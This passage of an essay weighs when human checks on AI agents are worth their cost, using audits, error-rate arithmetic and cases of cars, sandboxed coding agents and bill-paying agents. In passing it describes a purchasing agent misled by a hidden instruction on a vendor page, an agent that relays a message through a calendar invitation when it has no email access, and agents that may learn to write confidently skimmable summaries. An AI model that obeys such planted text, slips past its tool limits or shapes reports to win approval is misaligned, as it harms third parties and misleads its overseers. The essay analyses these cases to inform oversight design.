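Users who weigh only their own losses skip checks that would protect other people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) adds that the people affected often have no way to object. If a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel, for example, that passenger may not know whom to ask for a correction. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described how software controls an agent's use of its tools, but only 6 described where someone could step in, and only 1 described how an affected person could challenge an action. The audit covered only public material, so undisclosed safeguards may exist.

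The best alternative to a limit is to make someone pay for the harm and let them decide how to prevent it. But this works only if the victim can trace the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The vendor, the model, the software that fetched the page and the firm that allowed the agent to buy all contribute to the loss. Without a record of what the agent read and did, a court could hardly divide the loss among them, and the rival that lost the sale may never learn why.

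Irreversible acts are another reason to limit autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something that can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore put checks before such acts, and before acts that affect people other than the user. An agent that needs consent for a payment, for example, has to ask before the payment goes through.

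Suppliers can reply that such acts are too rare to justify more than a narrow limit. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, reviewing only the irreversible actions would mean 8 checks per 1,000 actions. Even at five minutes each, those checks would cost $32, compared with $400 for checking all 1,000. An agent that answers customers all day would need many more checks.

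A narrow limit also works only if the people setting it recognise which acts matter. In a submission to the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent without access to email that finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A rule that covered only the email tool would not prevent this.

The argument for limits that is most closely tied to the loop between trust and autonomy is that users cannot tell when they trust a product too much. When programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were almost as confident as when they had fixed one. Telling such people to check whenever they feel unsure would not help much.

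But a product may not be able to detect the overshoot either. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the programmers' successes from their failures. The programmers spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, and spent more of that time not typing, but a product can't detect whether someone who has stopped typing is thinking about the task or doing something else. This is a reason to prefer audits to throttles that infer inattention from behaviour, at least for coding.

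Mitchell and colleagues support limits partly because careless approval could make future agents harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as signs of good work and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, though the researchers did not measure this effect. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent acts, and agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

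### The case against limits

Limits can make an agent much less useful. In its NIST submission, Anthropic argues that if people had to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* also warns that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent.

This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but few people defend such a rule. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all the changes at once. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping and reviewing nothing to unbounded autonomy, and recommends stopping the agent only for high-risk decisions. Critics and suppliers therefore disagree more about who should set limits than about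 whether to have them.

Anthropic wrote in February that it was too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of human involvement, such as approval of every action, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. The effect of such rules would depend on how regulators test effectiveness. The paid testers could have stopped every dangerous command with one click, but most did not. A minimum catch rate for planted errors would be harder to meet than a requirement that people be able to intervene, and would still leave suppliers free to choose the design.

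Limits can also be paternalistic. If a programmer risks only his own weekend project, it is hard to see why a supplier should make him check it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that users of OpenClaw resented requests to approve steps they had already authorised. But they did not object to every check. One user kept a single rule for an agent that contacted websites: "nothing sends without a human."

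If the programmer would choose differently knowing the true error rate, that is a reason to tell him the rate rather than take the choice away. A limit is easier to justify when someone else bears the loss. The workers in the model by Huang and colleagues are well informed, so an employer that requires checks from them is protecting itself from their failures rather than correcting their judgement.

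Limits designed for beginners slow skilled users down, but the experiment suggests that whether to exempt skilled users depends on the limit. At a 5% error rate, a compulsory check is worth $0.40 when an advanced programmer makes it, but not when a beginner does. Beginners gain more from limits on what the agent can do, such as a sandbox, because these work even when the user misses the error. The exact figures are uncertain because only six of the programmers were beginners and seven were advanced.

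Experience with agents is a worse reason for an exemption, because programmers who often used agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did. A product that relaxed its limits after a certain number of sessions or miles would be granting exemptions based on use rather than skill.

Annoyed users may also get around a limit and check less than before. Suppose they currently check half of an agent's actions, which costs them $750 per 1,000 actions at a 5% error rate. Requiring them to check everything cuts this to $500 for those who comply, but those who switch off all the prompts pay $1,000. If more than half switch them off, the requirement costs users more than it saves them. This is a serious risk for prompts, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start without permission checks. Fewer interruptions, or a limit that users can't switch off,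 would reduce the risk.

### What decides whether a limit pays

The checking rule can serve as a test for limits if it uses the true error rate and counts everyone's losses:

e × d × (the user's loss + other people's loss) > c

As before, e is the true error rate, d is the share of errors that a check finds, and c is the cost of a check. Whether a limit is worth its cost depends mainly on four conditions.

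If someone can easily undo an error, the loss is small and a later check may be enough, depending on how much damage accumulates before anyone looks. The purchasing agent in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeats its bad order forty times before the monthly review, paying 20% above the market price each time. A weekly review would have stopped it after about ten orders.

The book also gives a formula for errors that spread. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one such action if errors don't spread, and β the strength of the spreading. The cost per action is then

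c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

For an agent with a 1% error rate, h is $0.20. If errors don't spread (β = 0), reviewing nothing is cheapest, at $200 per 1,000 actions. With β = 1.5, reviewing nothing costs $500, reviewing everything costs $400, and reviewing two-thirds of actions costs $367. So when errors spread, checks that would otherwise be wasteful can be worth paying for. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, and nobody has yet measured β for a real agent.

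The case for a compulsory limit on autonomy is stronger when people other than the user bear much of the loss from a product's mistakes, because even a well-informed user may then check its work too little. When users bear all the loss, accurate information is usually enough.

When people catch few errors, a supplier should restrict what the agent can do, or use a better reviewer, before adding more prompts. Visible mistakes may sharpen attention only briefly. In one experiment, programmers fixed 50% of hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven tasks are too few to show how quickly attention fades.

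Feedback may help for longer. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out, though they had also had more practice by then.

**How fast the product and its tasks change.** If an agent's error rate started at 5% and halved every six months, a requirement to check everything would stop being worthwhile after about seven months. A limit on a fast-improving agent should therefore expire unless new audits support it. But if users give the agent harder tasks, an old audit may make it look safer than it is.

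### A car on a city street

Nobody can undo an injury, and the person injured may be a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. The driver has to catch a mistake within seconds, so reviewing the trip afterwards can't replace paying attention during it.

Some invented figures illustrate when it is worthwhile for a driver to watch the road constantly. At 20 miles an hour, watching takes three minutes a mile, which is worth $2.40 if the driver's time is worth $48 an hour. Suppose the car makes 2 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles, an attentive driver catches 80% of them, and each one that gets through costs everyone involved a total of $500,000 on average. Watching then saves $8 a mile. It stops being worthwhile only when the car makes fewer than 0.6 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles.

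Until then, a limit that depends on the driver's attention is justified, even if it annoys the driver. The car should still withdraw autonomy gradually, for example by not starting new manoeuvres. If some mistakes happen too quickly for anyone to catch, the carmaker should disable the feature in the conditions where they occur. A new software version that changes how the car behaves in traffic should also have to requalify for the same autonomy.

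### A coding agent in a sandbox

Making the user approve each command would mostly waste time when an agent works in a sealed sandbox with a recent backup. The user can discard a bad edit, and nobody else is affected while the code stays inside. Anthropic argues in its NIST submission that a tighter boundary allows an agent more freedom within it, and that holds here.

The check belongs where the code leaves the sandbox, because a security hole can harm other people once the program is in use. If the 1,000 edits leave in 20 batches and each batch takes five minutes to review, the reviews cost $80 instead of $400. With a 2% error rate and a $20 loss per error, they break even if they catch one error in five. If customers could lose data, the reviews would be justified even if they caught fewer errors.

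Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A user who tires of this may give the agent access to the network or to real files, and the case for letting the agent work unsupervised then no longer applies.

### An agent with access to a bank account

An agent that pays bills may spend most of its time on harmless steps, such as reading invoices and comparing dates. Only the payments need a strict limit, because the money may be impossible to recover. The limit should apply before the payment and not depend on how much the user trusts the agent.

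Part of the limit can work without anyone's attention. Anthropic's NIST submission points out that an agent that makes payments does not need to be able to pay just anyone. The user could approve a list of payees once and set a daily cap. With a cap of $300, an agent that went wrong could lose at most $300 if the user checked the account every day, but up to $9,000 if she checked it only every 30 days.

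The agent would then have to ask only about new payees and unusually large amounts. If that happened five times a month, the user could spend several minutes on each request. The request should show the payee and amount as the bank has recorded them because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, the system that acted may also write the explanation justifying its action.

Even a careful user can approve a bad payment if nothing about it looks wrong. The purchasing agent's orders went to a real vendor for goods the firm needed, and only the price was too high. To catch this, the firm would need to compare the price with one from a source the agent did not choose.
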